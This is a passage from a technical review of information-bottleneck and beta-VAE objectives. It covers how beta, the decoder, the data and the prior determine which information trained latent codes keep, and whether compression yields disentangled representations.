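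Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, found severe problems with the exact bottleneck objective for training classifiers. One is that the objective can be infinite for a deterministic network, because a noiseless continuous latent can carry unlimited information about a continuous input. A later talk on joint work with Amjad, *how not to train your neural network* (2019), added that an informative latent may still be fragile or need a complicated classifier. It attributed the successes of bottleneck training to the remedies for these problems, which are noise, a built-in decision rule, and better-behaved substitutes for the information terms. The 2016 loss includes all three, so its results support the variational loss itself but are only weak evidence for the bottleneck principle behind it.

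### When the label is a function of the input

In most classification datasets, each image has exactly one label, so Kolchinsky and colleagues' theorem about deterministic targets applies to the experiments above as well as to autoencoders. With ten equally likely classes, a code that stores only the label carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and has an ideal loss of 3.32β bits, while an empty latent has a loss of 3.32 bits. The label code therefore has the lowest loss at every β between 0 and 1, and minimizing the loss in that range never yields a code with, say, 2 bits.

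A class-dependent prior, as described earlier, removes even the switch at β = 1. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* uses this kind of prior and argues that a single limit on I(X;Z) is too coarse for deep classification. If the prior matches the distribution of latents within each class, the rate equals I(X;Z|Y). When the label is a function of the input, the label code is then optimal for every β above zero, so β still doesn't control how much information the latent keeps about the label.

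Noisy labels are different. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) describes an experiment with images of the digits 0 and 1 in which the training labels were wrong 20% of the time. In the notation used here, accuracy on the true labels stayed at chance for β above 0.31 and rose sharply just below it. We can compare this with the ideal threshold. For two equally likely labels, each flipped with probability p, Tavakoli and Bose's analysis implies that an informative code is best when

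β < (1 − 2p)²

With p = 0.2, the ideal objective's threshold is 0.36, close to where the trained networks started learning. The same paper reports that with very noisy labels, learning can begin only near β = 0.002, which corresponds to flipping about 48% of the labels.

If some classes are harder to tell apart than others, there can be several thresholds. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) studies a small problem with three inputs and three classes whose labels are noisy. As β falls, the best encoder first separates one input from the other two, then separates those two at a second threshold. Here the order in which classes become worth distinguishing as β varies reveals structure in the data.

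### What sets the threshold near 0.01?

The digits in the 2016 experiment had clean labels, so the ideal threshold was 1, about a hundred times the value at which the error rose. Alemi and colleagues explain that above 0.01 the latent carries fewer than 3.32 bits, too few to represent ten classes. This describes how the classifier fails, but it doesn't explain why training would leave so few bits in the latent when the ideal objective keeps all 3.32.

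Mismatch can't account for a complete collapse at β = 0.01. A classifier with a distortion of 0.05 nats and a rate of 10 bits (6.93 nats) has a loss of 0.05 + 6.93β, which already includes any decoder and prior mismatch. An empty latent has a loss of 2.303 nats, which is lower only when β exceeds 0.33. If training produced an empty latent at a much lower β, it would have missed a better solution.

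The networks' limitations can explain a smaller rise in error. At β = 0.02, raising the distortion from 0.05 to 0.10 nats lowers the loss if it saves more than 2.5 nats of rate. So if a network needs several extra bits to classify the last few ambiguous digits correctly, minimizing the loss will leave those digits misclassified at a low β. When the error is only about 1%, a few more mistakes look like a sharp rise.

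The two-dimensional version of the experiment also suggests that the threshold isn't a property of the digits. Alemi and colleagues found that a classifier with a two-dimensional latent still predicted well at β = 0.1. A 256-dimensional encoder could nearly copy it by setting μ = 0 and σ = 1 in the other 254 dimensions, which adds nothing to the KL term. The copy wouldn't be exact, because the noise in the two-dimensional encoder could be correlated. The comparison is also rough because the two-dimensional classifiers made more errors overall.

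In later experiments, the change came at other values of β. Kolchinsky and colleagues saw networks trained on digits switch at a β of about 0.45 instead of 1. They list imperfect optimisation, errors in estimating information, a limited encoder, decoder mismatch and the noise of gradient descent as possible causes. In Tavakoli and Bose's experiments with 5,000 digits, accuracy fell gradually, from 95.6% at β = 0.0097 to 93.3% at 0.07, 86.3% at 0.26 and 67.7% at 0.5. Their prior was a Gaussian with a fitted mean and variance, so some of the difference may come from the fixed scale of N(0, I). Because the thresholds differ this much on the same kind of data, the value of 0.01 mainly reflects the networks and how they were trained.

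### The dispute over the two Markov chains

Splitting I(X;Z) into relevant and irrelevant parts requires the chain Y–X–Z, but the neural version also has the chain X–Z–Y. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* argues that requiring both is too restrictive, and shows that we can drop the first chain and still have a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + average of log p(y|z) + I(Y;Z|X) + L(Y;Z|X)

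The average is over latents drawn from the encoder given x alone. L is the "lautum information", which is mutual information with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. The last two terms are never negative, and the paper interprets them as measuring how far training violates Y–X–Z.

The restriction would be serious, because if both chains held for the true target, the latent would have to keep all the information the input has about the target, leaving no trade-off between compression and prediction. In the earlier odd-or-even example, where the encoder is right with probability 0.9, the latent leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the target, but the input leaves none, so X–Z–Y fails.

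However, the usual derivation doesn't require both chains for the same variable. Kolchinsky and colleagues write the chain as Y–X–Z–Ŷ, where the decoder's prediction Ŷ depends on z alone, unlike the true target Y. If the encoder receives only x, then Y–X–Z holds exactly, whatever the network's weights are, and both extra terms are zero. They can be positive only in a joint distribution where the latent still depends on the label given the input.

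The paper's other conclusion is more useful in practice. The paper argues that the essential requirement of a bottleneck is that the latent does not depend directly on the target. An encoder that received the label could copy it, and would have nothing to copy when given a new image without a label.

### One family of losses

*Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* describes many losses using two diagrams. The encoder diagram shows which variables the latents compress, and the decoder diagram shows which variables they must predict. The loss penalises information along the arrows of the first diagram and rewards information along the arrows of the second. Suppose the encoder diagram is X → Z, where X is the input and Z is the latent. The decoder diagram Z → X then gives the β-VAE, and Z → Y gives the supervised loss, where Y is the target. Using both decoder arrows gives a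 loss that requires Z to predict both X and Y.

According to the paper, we shouldn't cancel the two I(X;Z) terms in the β-VAE because they have different variational bounds. The bounds do differ, by the two mismatches, but for data passed through the encoder both terms are the same amount of information. The diagrams show that the autoencoder and the supervised model have losses of the same form, but they don't separately define what is relevant for the autoencoder.

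The framework's experiments use a second view as the target. Each training example was a pair of images of the same digit, drawn by different people in most cases. One image was rotated and rescaled at random, and the other had a noisy background. The networks never saw the labels. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the latents of the noisy images, with these results:

| What the latent had to predict | Best accuracy | Best β |
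|---|---|---|
| Its own image | 96.3% | 0.031 |
| The other image | 90.4% | 0.002 |
| Both images | 95.4% | 0.063 |
| Both images, with β fixed at 1 | 89.6% | 1 |
| Its own image and the other image's latent | 97.8% | 0.008 |

A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels reached 90.8%. Each result in the table is the best from a search over latent sizes, and also over β when β wasn't fixed.

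Using the other image as the target did worse than reconstructing the input and no better than raw pixels. In theory, it should be an excellent target, because the two images in a pair share only the digit. Every image of a 3 therefore gives the same distribution over possible partners, and the ideal code records only the digit. The likely reason for the poor result is the decoder, a Gaussian with fixed variance. Given only the digit, the best it can predict is a blurred average of many rotated and rescaled images, which reduces the squared error very little.

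The best method avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to predict the partner's pixels. It gives each image its own latent and trains an additional network to estimate the information the two latents share. With ten times as many training pairs, its error rate fell by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the β-VAE. A separate target defines precisely which information is relevant, but whether a network finds that information still depends on how the loss measures prediction.

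### Separating what to encode from how much to send

In the Gaussian solution, β changes only the scale α. With many dimensions, the best encoder first converts x into coordinates that don't depend on β, then gives each coordinate its own scale, which β determines. A coordinate whose correlation with the target is ρ gets a nonzero scale only when β is below ρ². Tavakoli and Bose ask whether we can also separate these two steps for non-Gaussian data, by learning features F(X) once without a rate penalty and then training a small compressor for each β.

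The answer depends on how much information about the target the features lose, which they call the sufficiency deficit:

ε = I(X;Y|F(X))

If ε is zero, a compressor that sees only the features can do as well as the best encoder that sees the whole input, at every β. Otherwise, for a finite set of inputs, its disadvantage approaches ε as β approaches zero. The paper also derives an upper limit on the disadvantage that holds for every β, but it is loose. For digits, the estimated ε is 0.009 nats, while the limit is 0.39 nats.

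They also split the distortion exactly, in the notation used here:

D − H(Y|X) = ε + I(F(X);Y|Z) + decoder mismatch

The three terms are the losses from the features, the compressor and the decoder. Only the feature loss is independent of β, so reducing it once reduces it for every value of β.

But good features don't guarantee a good compressor. In one example, the target is the product of two random signs, flipped 10% of the time. The product is a perfect feature because it contains everything relevant to the target, and the best compressor flips it with a probability that depends on β. Adding Gaussian noise to the product instead is always worse when β is below 0.64. The Gaussian encoder common in variational models can therefore make compression worse even when the features are perfect.

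Their main experiment used four image datasets: the handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN), and two sets of photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). Each had ten classes and 5,000 training images. For the separated method, they trained a convolutional network to classify the images, froze it, and passed its ten class probabilities to a compressor. They trained a new compressor and decoder for each of eight values of β between 0.005 and 0.5. For comparison, they trained a complete bottleneck network from scratch at each value. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

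The separated method averaged 65.6% accuracy across datasets and values of β, compared with 57.3% for the complete networks. It needed 7.7 times less computation, by the paper's estimate, and about half the training time. Its accuracy advantage was largest under strong compression and only 1.6 percentage points at β = 0.005.

The accuracy figures alone give too favourable a picture. At low β, the complete networks had lower distortion, and their stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Their average loss was also lower, at 1.414 nats against 1.487. At β = 0.5, we can calculate the loss for each dataset from the reported distortion and rate:

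| Dataset | Accuracy, separated | Accuracy, complete | Loss, separated (nats) | Loss, complete (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.8% | 67.7% | 1.822 | 1.821 |
| SVHN | 48.8% | 19.5% | 2.230 | 2.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 10.3% | 2.300 | 2.304 |
| STL-10 | 31.8% | 13.0% | 2.278 | 2.283 |

The two methods have almost the same loss on every dataset, although on SVHN one stores nothing and the other classifies nearly half of the images correctly. Autoencoders showed the same kind of near-tie. Low accuracy under strong compression therefore doesn't always mean that training failed. On CIFAR-10 at β = 0.259, the complete networks had lower accuracy (26.7% against 46.2%) but also lower loss (2.09 nats against 2.14). On SVHN at the same β, they had higher loss (2.15 nats against 1.97), so training did miss a better solution there.

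These results also bear on why labels and β trade off in practice, when under the theory for deterministic labels they shouldn't. Small networks trained on 5,000 photographs can't predict the labels well, so the labels are effectively noisy for them, and the rate falls gradually as β rises. The separated method also shows that training on labels finds the relevant features without the rate penalty. The penalty then controls how much of that information is kept.

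Binucci and Banelli (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization*, reach a similar division for Gaussian data when the latent must fit into a fixed number of bits. They found that allocating the bits to maximise information about the target worked better than optimising the standard bottleneck objective. This makes sense because the bit budget already limits the rate, so a further penalty on I(X;Z) can only move the code away from the best prediction the budget allows.

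## Which information about the input do trained latents keep?

When the target is a label, the loss defines which information is relevant. An autoencoder's loss contains no label, yet classifiers trained on its latents often work well. To see when to expect this, we can start with Gaussian data, for which the optimal code has an exact formula.

### A threshold on variance

Suppose the input consists of independent Gaussian components, each with its own latent dimension, and the decoder's noise has a fixed variance τ². As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the best squared error for each component is βτ², as long as this is below the component's variance λ. The latent therefore keeps a component only if λ exceeds βτ², at a rate of

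½ ln( λ / βτ² )

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves that this is the global optimum for linear encoders and decoders. The rule also covers correlated pixels because, as Lucas and colleagues show, a linear variational autoencoder recovers the data's principal components. These are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them.

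With τ² = 0.5 and three components, the rates in nats are:

| Variance of the component | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Suppose a label records only whether the third component is positive. At β = 0.5, the autoencoder's latent stores 2.08 nats about the input and nothing about the label. An ideal bottleneck with the label as its target would store the label's 0.693 nats and nothing about the other two components. The autoencoder starts to store the third component only when β falls below 0.2, and by then it stores 3.0 nats about the first two.

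The two methods also respond differently to a change of units. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) proves that the best bottleneck code for Gaussian variables selects directions by how well they predict the target. Multiplying the third component by ten doesn't change how well it predicts anything, so the bottleneck treats it as before. But the multiplication raises the component's variance from 0.1 to 10, so the autoencoder now gives it the highest rate of the three.

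The prior's variance doesn't appear in the threshold. Wang and Ziyin point out that changing the variance can neither cause nor prevent collapse in their model, so setting it to one doesn't affect which components survive.

The theorem also covers targets other than the input, with λ becoming the variance in the target that a direction of the input explains. A supervised model with a fixed Gaussian decoder therefore ranks directions by how much of the target's variance they explain. If the target has several coordinates, this ranking depends on their units, because recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000.

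Wang and Ziyin tested the thresholds on handwritten digits, using nonlinear networks with 2,048 hidden units, five latent dimensions and τ² = 1. The five largest variances in the digits are 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57, so the linear theory predicts that one latent dimension drops out as β passes each of these values. The images the networks generated became blurrier and less varied as dimensions dropped out, and the networks collapsed completely at a β of about 5, as predicted.

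### Variance and usefulness in photographs

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions with the most variance are the useful ones. They used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. When they kept only the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, a classifier reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

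The experiment shows that an image can keep 90% of its variance and lose much of the information needed to classify it. It doesn't show that a single low-variance direction is more useful than a single high-variance one, because photographs concentrate their variance in a few directions and the bottom set therefore probably contains many more of them.

The same rule applies to noise. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) notes that a reconstruction loss encourages a model to represent nuisance variation and noise along with everything else. In the example above, the component with variance 4 would get the highest rate even if it were camera noise.

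### Label information in β-VAEs trained without labels

Fertig and colleagues measured how much label information β-VAEs keep when trained without labels. They trained the architectures from *Fixing a Broken ELBO* at many values of β, on black-and-white digits and on Omniglot's handwritten characters. They then trained a separate two-layer classifier on the latents, which gives a lower bound on the label information.

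The first of several baselines discards information at random from a perfect lossless compression. Such a compression takes about 79.8 nats per digit, so a random 20 nats would contain about a quarter of the label's 2.3 nats, or 0.58 nats.

The second baseline is noisy principal component analysis. It keeps the top 30 principal components (42 for Omniglot), rescales them to equal variance and adds equal Gaussian noise to each. With 30 components, a rate of 20 nats corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6. This baseline tests whether the coarse geometry of the images is enough to explain the result. Unlike the optimal linear code above, it gives every component the same rate, so a linear autoencoder could do better.

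The remaining baselines had no limit on their rate. Two were untrained networks with random weights, one fully connected and one convolutional, and two were ordinary classifiers trained on the images themselves.

On digits, many of the β-VAEs kept clearly more label information than random discarding or noisy PCA. Models whose decoder treats pixels as independent generally kept nearly all the label information at rates of about 17 nats and above. One model with an autoregressive decoder kept nearly all of it at about 8 nats, where random discarding would leave 0.23 nats. The β-VAEs kept more label information than the untrained convolutional network and came within 0.05 nats of the most that any trained classifier extracted from the images.

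The result is conservative because the rate is an upper bound and the measured label information is a lower bound. The latents of the digit models therefore contain far more label information than their size alone would explain.

The result was much weaker on Omniglot. When the label was the character's alphabet, one of 50, most models matched random discarding or did worse. Models with an autoregressive decoder and a fixed Gaussian prior roughly matched noisy PCA. A few networks with rates near 10 nats kept somewhat more information about the alphabet than random discarding would. When the label was the character itself, one of 1,623, this advantage was larger than for alphabets but still much smaller than on digits. The choice of prior also mattered more than for digits.

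### Why shared information survives

Fertig and colleagues explain the digit result by the way distortion adds up over pixels. If the decoder treats pixels as independent given the latent, then

D = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Z) + decoder mismatch

where Xᵢ is one pixel. A fact that affects many pixels appears in many terms of the second sum, but the latent pays for it only once.

For example, suppose one coin toss sets the colour of eight pixels together, and two further tosses set one pixel each. Storing any of the three tosses adds 0.693 nats to the rate. Storing the first lowers the distortion by 5.545 nats, while storing either of the others lowers it by only 0.693. At β = 2, only storing the first toss lowers the loss. With an autoregressive decoder, which can copy the first pixel's colour to the next seven, storing any of the three tosses lowers the distortion by the same 0.693 nats.

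This is closely related to the variance threshold, since eight pixels that change together have eight times the variance of one pixel along their shared direction. It may also explain why the two datasets differ. A digit's identity affects the colour of many pixels, but an alphabet contains characters of many shapes, so knowing the alphabet probably doesn't help much in predicting any particular pixel.

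The explanation fits the general pattern, in which independent-pixel decoders kept more label information, but not the run at 8 nats. An autoregressive decoder can fill in the edges and thickness of strokes from neighbouring pixels, so the latent in that run may have stored mainly the digit's identity. The run shows that this can happen, but one run isn't enough to establish that it usually does.

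The same distinction qualifies the claim in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* that expressive decoders worsen the problem of latents encoding irrelevant detail. Training favors storing detail in the latent when the decoder can draw whatever detail the latent specifies, but storing it is unnecessary when the decoder can predict it from other pixels.

### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Many image autoencoders now combine squared pixel error with other losses. Some add a perceptual loss, which compares the features a pretrained vision network computes from the original and the reconstruction. Others add an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network trained to tell reconstructions from real images.

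If the loss in the three-component example weights errors in the third component 20 times as heavily, that component's variance of 0.1 counts as 2. At β = 1, its rate rises from zero to 0.693 nats, twice that of the second component, even though the data, the prior and β are unchanged.

*How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* compares the ideal rates for different losses. A feature network can stretch the difference between two images by at most some factor L, so a reconstruction with a squared pixel error of Δ has a squared feature error of at most L²Δ. The ideal rate for a feature error of L²Δ is therefore never higher than the ideal rate for a pixel error of Δ. A small feature error does not guarantee a small pixel error, because images with different pixels can have nearly the same features.

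To see what trained networks do, the researchers trained autoencoders on faces and on Tiny ImageNet. They mixed pixel error with a perceptual or adversarial loss. The added loss made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the mix, and they used five values of β from 0.1 to 5. In every configuration they tested, the rate at a given β fell as the share of the added loss rose.

A lower rate at the same β is hard to interpret, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the distortion. The researchers addressed this by rescaling each loss so that its share equalled its contribution to the gradient, but other ways of equalising the scales are possible. In their second experiment, they avoided the problem by adjusting β during training to hold the rate at 20, 60, 100 or 140. At each rate, a larger share of perceptual or adversarial loss made the encoder's variances more equal across dimensions, although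 the effect was small at a rate of 20.

One argument is that pixel error concentrates the rate on the few directions with the most pixel variance, whereas feature losses treat many pixel differences as equivalent and so spread the rate more evenly. This is exact only for Gaussian data with a linear decoder and a quadratic loss. For deep networks, it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

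These experiments measured the amount of information and its spread, and give less evidence about its content. Sample face reconstructions had sharper details and preserved the person's identity better when the perceptual share was larger.

### The effect of the training data and added tasks

The distortion is an average over the training data, so errors on rare inputs add little to it. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, studied this by training β-VAEs with target rates between 0.3 and 10 nats on 200,000 images of 13 × 13 pixels. Each image contained two vertical corridors, one in the upper half and one in the lower half, each in one of 13 horizontal positions.

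When all positions were equally common, the model at 0.3 nats merged similar images into four groups, with each corridor either on the left or on the right. Identifying one of just two equally likely groups takes more than twice that many nats, so the encoder's noise must have blurred even these four groups heavily.

The researchers then made images with the lower corridor on the left ten times as common as the rest, without changing the loss or the networks. At 0.3 nats, the model now encoded the position of the lower corridor only when it was on the left. In its reconstructions of the rare images, the lower corridor was at position 3, in the middle of the common range.

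They also added classification tasks to the loss. Linear classifiers trained on the latents of the plain β-VAE could solve three of the four tasks. Training the β-VAE and the classifiers together let the model solve all four, but it reconstructed the images less accurately, because the extra target had moved some of the rate to information less useful for reconstruction.

D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, asked whether β-VAEs encode how many objects are in an image. They trained them on 50,000 images, each with 1 to 50 black squares of varying size, at target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats. A linear regression then predicted the number of squares from the latent. For comparison, they trained further models with an additional loss term for counting. The average errors, in squares, were:

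| Target rate (nats) | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction and counting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.08 | 3.70 |
| 5,000 | 1.71 | 0.80 |

At a high rate, a model trained without counts encoded the number fairly well. At 50 nats, both models encoded it poorly, and D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues conclude that limited capacity matters more than the objective.

But capacity alone can't be the reason. Identifying one of 50 numbers takes at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats, so 50 nats would be ample for the count. The counting model also had to reconstruct the image, and by the paper's estimate, the positions and sizes of 50 squares take about 511 nats. The count therefore competed for capacity with much more information about positions and sizes, which also reduces the reconstruction error. A model trained only to count, at the same rate, would be a better test.

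The researchers also compared the models with adults who judged which of two images contained more dots. Models with rates between 300 and 1,000 nats relied on the number of dots, rather than their size, about as much as the adults did. Models with lower rates relied more on size. This similarity in behaviour doesn't imply that people store 300 to 1,000 nats about an image.

### A decoder with prior knowledge

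A decoder that has already learned what images look like can supply plausible details by itself. Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *From Gist to Verbatim*. They froze all the weights of a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For each of 30 images, they trained only a small set of vectors to steer the model towards that image.

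After relatively few training steps, the model generated the right kind of subject, with varying poses, clothing and lighting. It reproduced the image itself only much later. Error in features that preserve surface detail took a median of 21.4 times as many steps to complete half of its decrease as error in semantic features.

They offer a simple model of why this happens. If a feature appears in a fraction p of the images that the model currently generates, training can change its frequency at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.21 for a broad feature with p = 0.3, but about 0.001 for a specific pose at a specific place with p = 0.001. They don't claim to have shown that the real network works this way. The semantic stage depends on what the frozen model has learned, so it could shrink or disappear for images very unlike the pretraining data.

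The training loss had no rate penalty, and the information that training stores first isn't necessarily what a limited rate would keep. The study's closest test of a capacity limit used one steering vector instead of eight. The single vector captured the semantic content about as quickly, but never came close to reproducing the image exactly. This is some evidence that, with a strong enough decoder, a small code can hold mainly semantic content even though the loss has no term for semantic content.

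### Compressed codes and human memory for images

*A compressed code for memory discrimination* applies these ideas to human memory. In its main task, participants judged whether 128 pictures of everyday objects belonged indoors or outdoors. In a surprise test, they then labelled 192 pictures as old, similar or new. The difficult cases were "lures", which resembled a picture from the first phase but were not identical to it. The study analysed 1,152 pairs of originals and lures, using several existing samples of 48 to 297 people.

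The researchers passed the pictures through several networks, including an ordinary autoencoder, a β-VAE, two image classifiers, and a system that converts images to text. For every network except the β-VAE, they used the distance between the features of an original and its lure to simulate how often someone would confuse the two. They then fitted a rate–distortion model to the simulated confusions to obtain a "lossiness" for each pair.

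Pairs with higher lossiness were easier for people to tell apart. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.40 for perceptual features and between 0.09 and 0.19 for semantic ones. Within one classifier, deeper layers, which respond to more abstract properties, gave stronger correlations. For the β-VAE, the correlation was below 0.07 and not significant.

The β-VAE is the only one of these networks trained with a free-energy loss, so this null result matters for any claim that the loss explains which details people remember. But the result is inconclusive, because the researchers measured the β-VAE's lossiness differently. They used the average reconstruction error of the two pictures, which reflects how hard the pictures are to compress rather than how much they differ. The ordinary autoencoder was also trained to reconstruct pixels, and its features did predict difficulty when the researchers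 used them to compare the two pictures. The difference in measurement may therefore explain the null result.

The positive correlations have a similar weakness. Lossiness comes from the distance between features, so the correlations may only show that people confuse pictures with similar features. The researchers ask what compression adds to this simpler account, and reply that it gives a model of the process and makes new predictions.

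One such prediction did use the β-VAE. It was based on how much each picture's rate fell per unit of added distortion. A group of 78 students, tested immediately and after a week, were more likely to mistake a lure for the original picture when that picture's rate fell more. Across the other samples, this measure gave less consistent results than lossiness.

The study also includes brain scans of 48 people. In two higher visual areas and two parts of the hippocampus, people whose brain activity had fewer dimensions on correct trials than on incorrect ones tended to discriminate better, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.44. Fewer dimensions are consistent with compression, but many kinds of code would have them, including one trained with labels.

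The evidence on human memory therefore doesn't single out the free-energy loss, and the experiments on networks help explain why. Although the loss limits the amount of information in a latent, the distortion measure, the architecture and the data determine which information it keeps.

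## Does compression explain latents that match single factors of the data?

Two latent codes can carry the same information about an image but arrange it differently. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give the example of faces that vary in the direction they look, skin brightness and hair length. One encoder might give each factor its own latent dimension, while another might store a different mixture of all three in every dimension. A decoder can undo the mixing, so both codes allow equally good reconstructions. But only the first lets us read hair length from a single number, or change that number without altering the other factors.

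Researchers call the first kind of code disentangled. Burgess and colleagues define it as one in which single latent dimensions respond to changes in single factors and hardly respond to changes in the others. One common score, the mutual information gap, takes the information that the most informative latent dimension carries about a factor, subtracts the information that the second most informative dimension carries, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The result is averaged over factors, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 means that the top two dimensions are equally informative about every factor.

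Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in *Beta-VAE* (2017) to learn latents that match single factors from unlabelled images. They described β as balancing the latent's capacity and independence against accurate reconstruction. The coordinates of the prior, N(0, I), are independent, so pulling the latent more strongly towards it should both compress the latent and separate the factors. In practice, separating them usually meant setting β above 1.

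### The argument from overlapping codes

Burgess and colleagues tried to explain why this should work. A high β makes the encoder's distributions broad and pushes them together, so the codes of different images overlap. The decoder then sometimes reconstructs the wrong image, which adds less distortion if the two images look alike. Distortion is therefore lowest when similar images are next to each other in the latent space.

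As they point out, this doesn't stop the axes from rotating relative to the factors, because a rotation keeps neighbouring points close together. They explain the alignment of axes with factors by differences in how much each factor helps reconstruction. If a decoder draws a small white shape a few pixels from its true position, most of the shape's pixels are wrong, whereas a slightly wrong size affects only the edge. The latent should therefore store position more precisely than size. A diagonal encoder, which has one σ per dimension and uncorrelated noise across dimensions, can do this only if position and size occupy different dimensions.

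### Moving blobs and sprites

Their first experiment used images of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. At β = 1, the model spread these two factors over four latent dimensions. A small step in the latent space usually moved the spot a little, but in some places it made the spot jump. Near these places, reconstructions sometimes contained two spots. At β = 150, the model used two dimensions and the spot moved smoothly.

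This supports the argument about overlap. It is weaker evidence for the argument about axes, because horizontal and vertical position matter about equally for reconstruction, so unequal precision does not obviously explain why latents would align with these two directions rather than the diagonals.

The next experiment used dSprites, a set of images of white shapes that vary in position, scale, shape and rotation. Burgess and colleagues gave the model these factors directly instead of the images. The model multiplied each factor by a learned number, added learned noise and passed the result to a decoder. During training they raised a target for the total rate from 0.5 to 25 nats and penalised any departure from it heavily. The reconstructions gained detail in this order:

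| Total rate (nats) | Factors visible in the reconstructions |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position |
| 7.3 | Position, scale |
| 15.4 | Position, scale, shape |
| 23.8 | Position, scale, shape, rotation |

Below 5 nats, the model split its whole rate equally between horizontal and vertical position. The order in which it encoded the factors is what we would expect from the variance threshold for Gaussian data. But the model received the factors already separated, so the experiment tests how a model allocates a limited rate, not whether an encoder can find the factors in pixels.

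Burgess and colleagues then trained a β-VAE on images of coloured sprites with the same rising target. Of its ten latent dimensions, five each followed one of vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, three followed colour, and two stayed empty. This is the result the argument predicts. The evidence is a set of sample images in which one dimension varies at a time, which shows that training can produce such a code but not how often it does. For images of chairs rendered from computer models, which have no agreed list of factors, they note that it is unclear what the axes should represent.

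### Rotating the latent

With a unit Gaussian prior, rotating the latent changes neither the mutual information nor the prior mismatch, so neither part of the rate singles out any axes. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the free energy doesn't change if we rotate the encoder's output and the decoder rotates it back before reconstructing.

*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves that compressing a β-VAE's latents towards a unit Gaussian favours the true factors no more than it favours any rotated mixture of them. The proof holds at every β, if the encoder can have any covariance matrix.

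They also trained β-VAEs on the sprites, averaging disentanglement scores over 100 networks per setting. With the prior N(0, I), raising β did not improve the scores. Gaussian priors with a different variance in each dimension gave higher scores at the same reconstruction error, and learning the variances improved the scores further. Student-t priors, which also change when rotated, improved the scores too. This fits the earlier result of Chalk and colleagues, whose model recovered individual bars with a Student-t distribution but not with a Gaussian one. Scores varied greatly between networks trained in the same way.

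The proof doesn't cover diagonal encoders. If the noise has variances of 0.1 and 0.5 in two dimensions, rotating the latent by 45 degrees makes the noise in the two new dimensions correlated, and a diagonal encoder can't produce correlated noise.

### An impossibility theorem

Choosing a prior without rotational symmetry doesn't remove the problem completely. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any two or more independent latents with a density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. A rotation does this for normal latents. If the latents are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each one to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

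One model can generate images from the original latents, while another starts from the mixed latents, unmixes them and then generates images in the same way. Both models generate any given image with the same probability, so we can't determine from unlabelled images which model is true. Yet a code that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

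The theorem covers arbitrary data and compares models only by the distribution of images they generate. Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that a method can exploit, and conclude that disentanglement needs a method with built-in preferences that match the data. Mathieu and colleagues reply that two models with the same distribution of images need not have the same free energy, because the encoder's noise favours smooth codes over contorted ones. They name rotation under N(0, I) as an important exception.

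### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues also compared six existing variants of the variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE and a version of Burgess and colleagues' rising target. Two add a penalty on the total correlation between latent dimensions, and the last two penalise the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and a factorised prior. They trained each method at six strengths of its penalty, from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of synthetic images or photographs of toys, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network design, ten latent dimensions and a diagonal Gaussian encoder. They measured disentanglement with six scores.

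On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random starting point. Because of differences in starting point, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. No strategy for choosing the penalty worked consistently across datasets for any of the methods. If compression were enough to separate factors, we would expect scores to rise more reliably with the penalty and depend less on the starting point.

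It was also hard to pick out the good runs without labels. The free energy, the rate, the reconstruction error and the total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried choosing a method and penalty by their score on one dataset and using them elsewhere. They counted how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model:

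| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would get at least 50%, so little of the advantage carried over to a new dataset.

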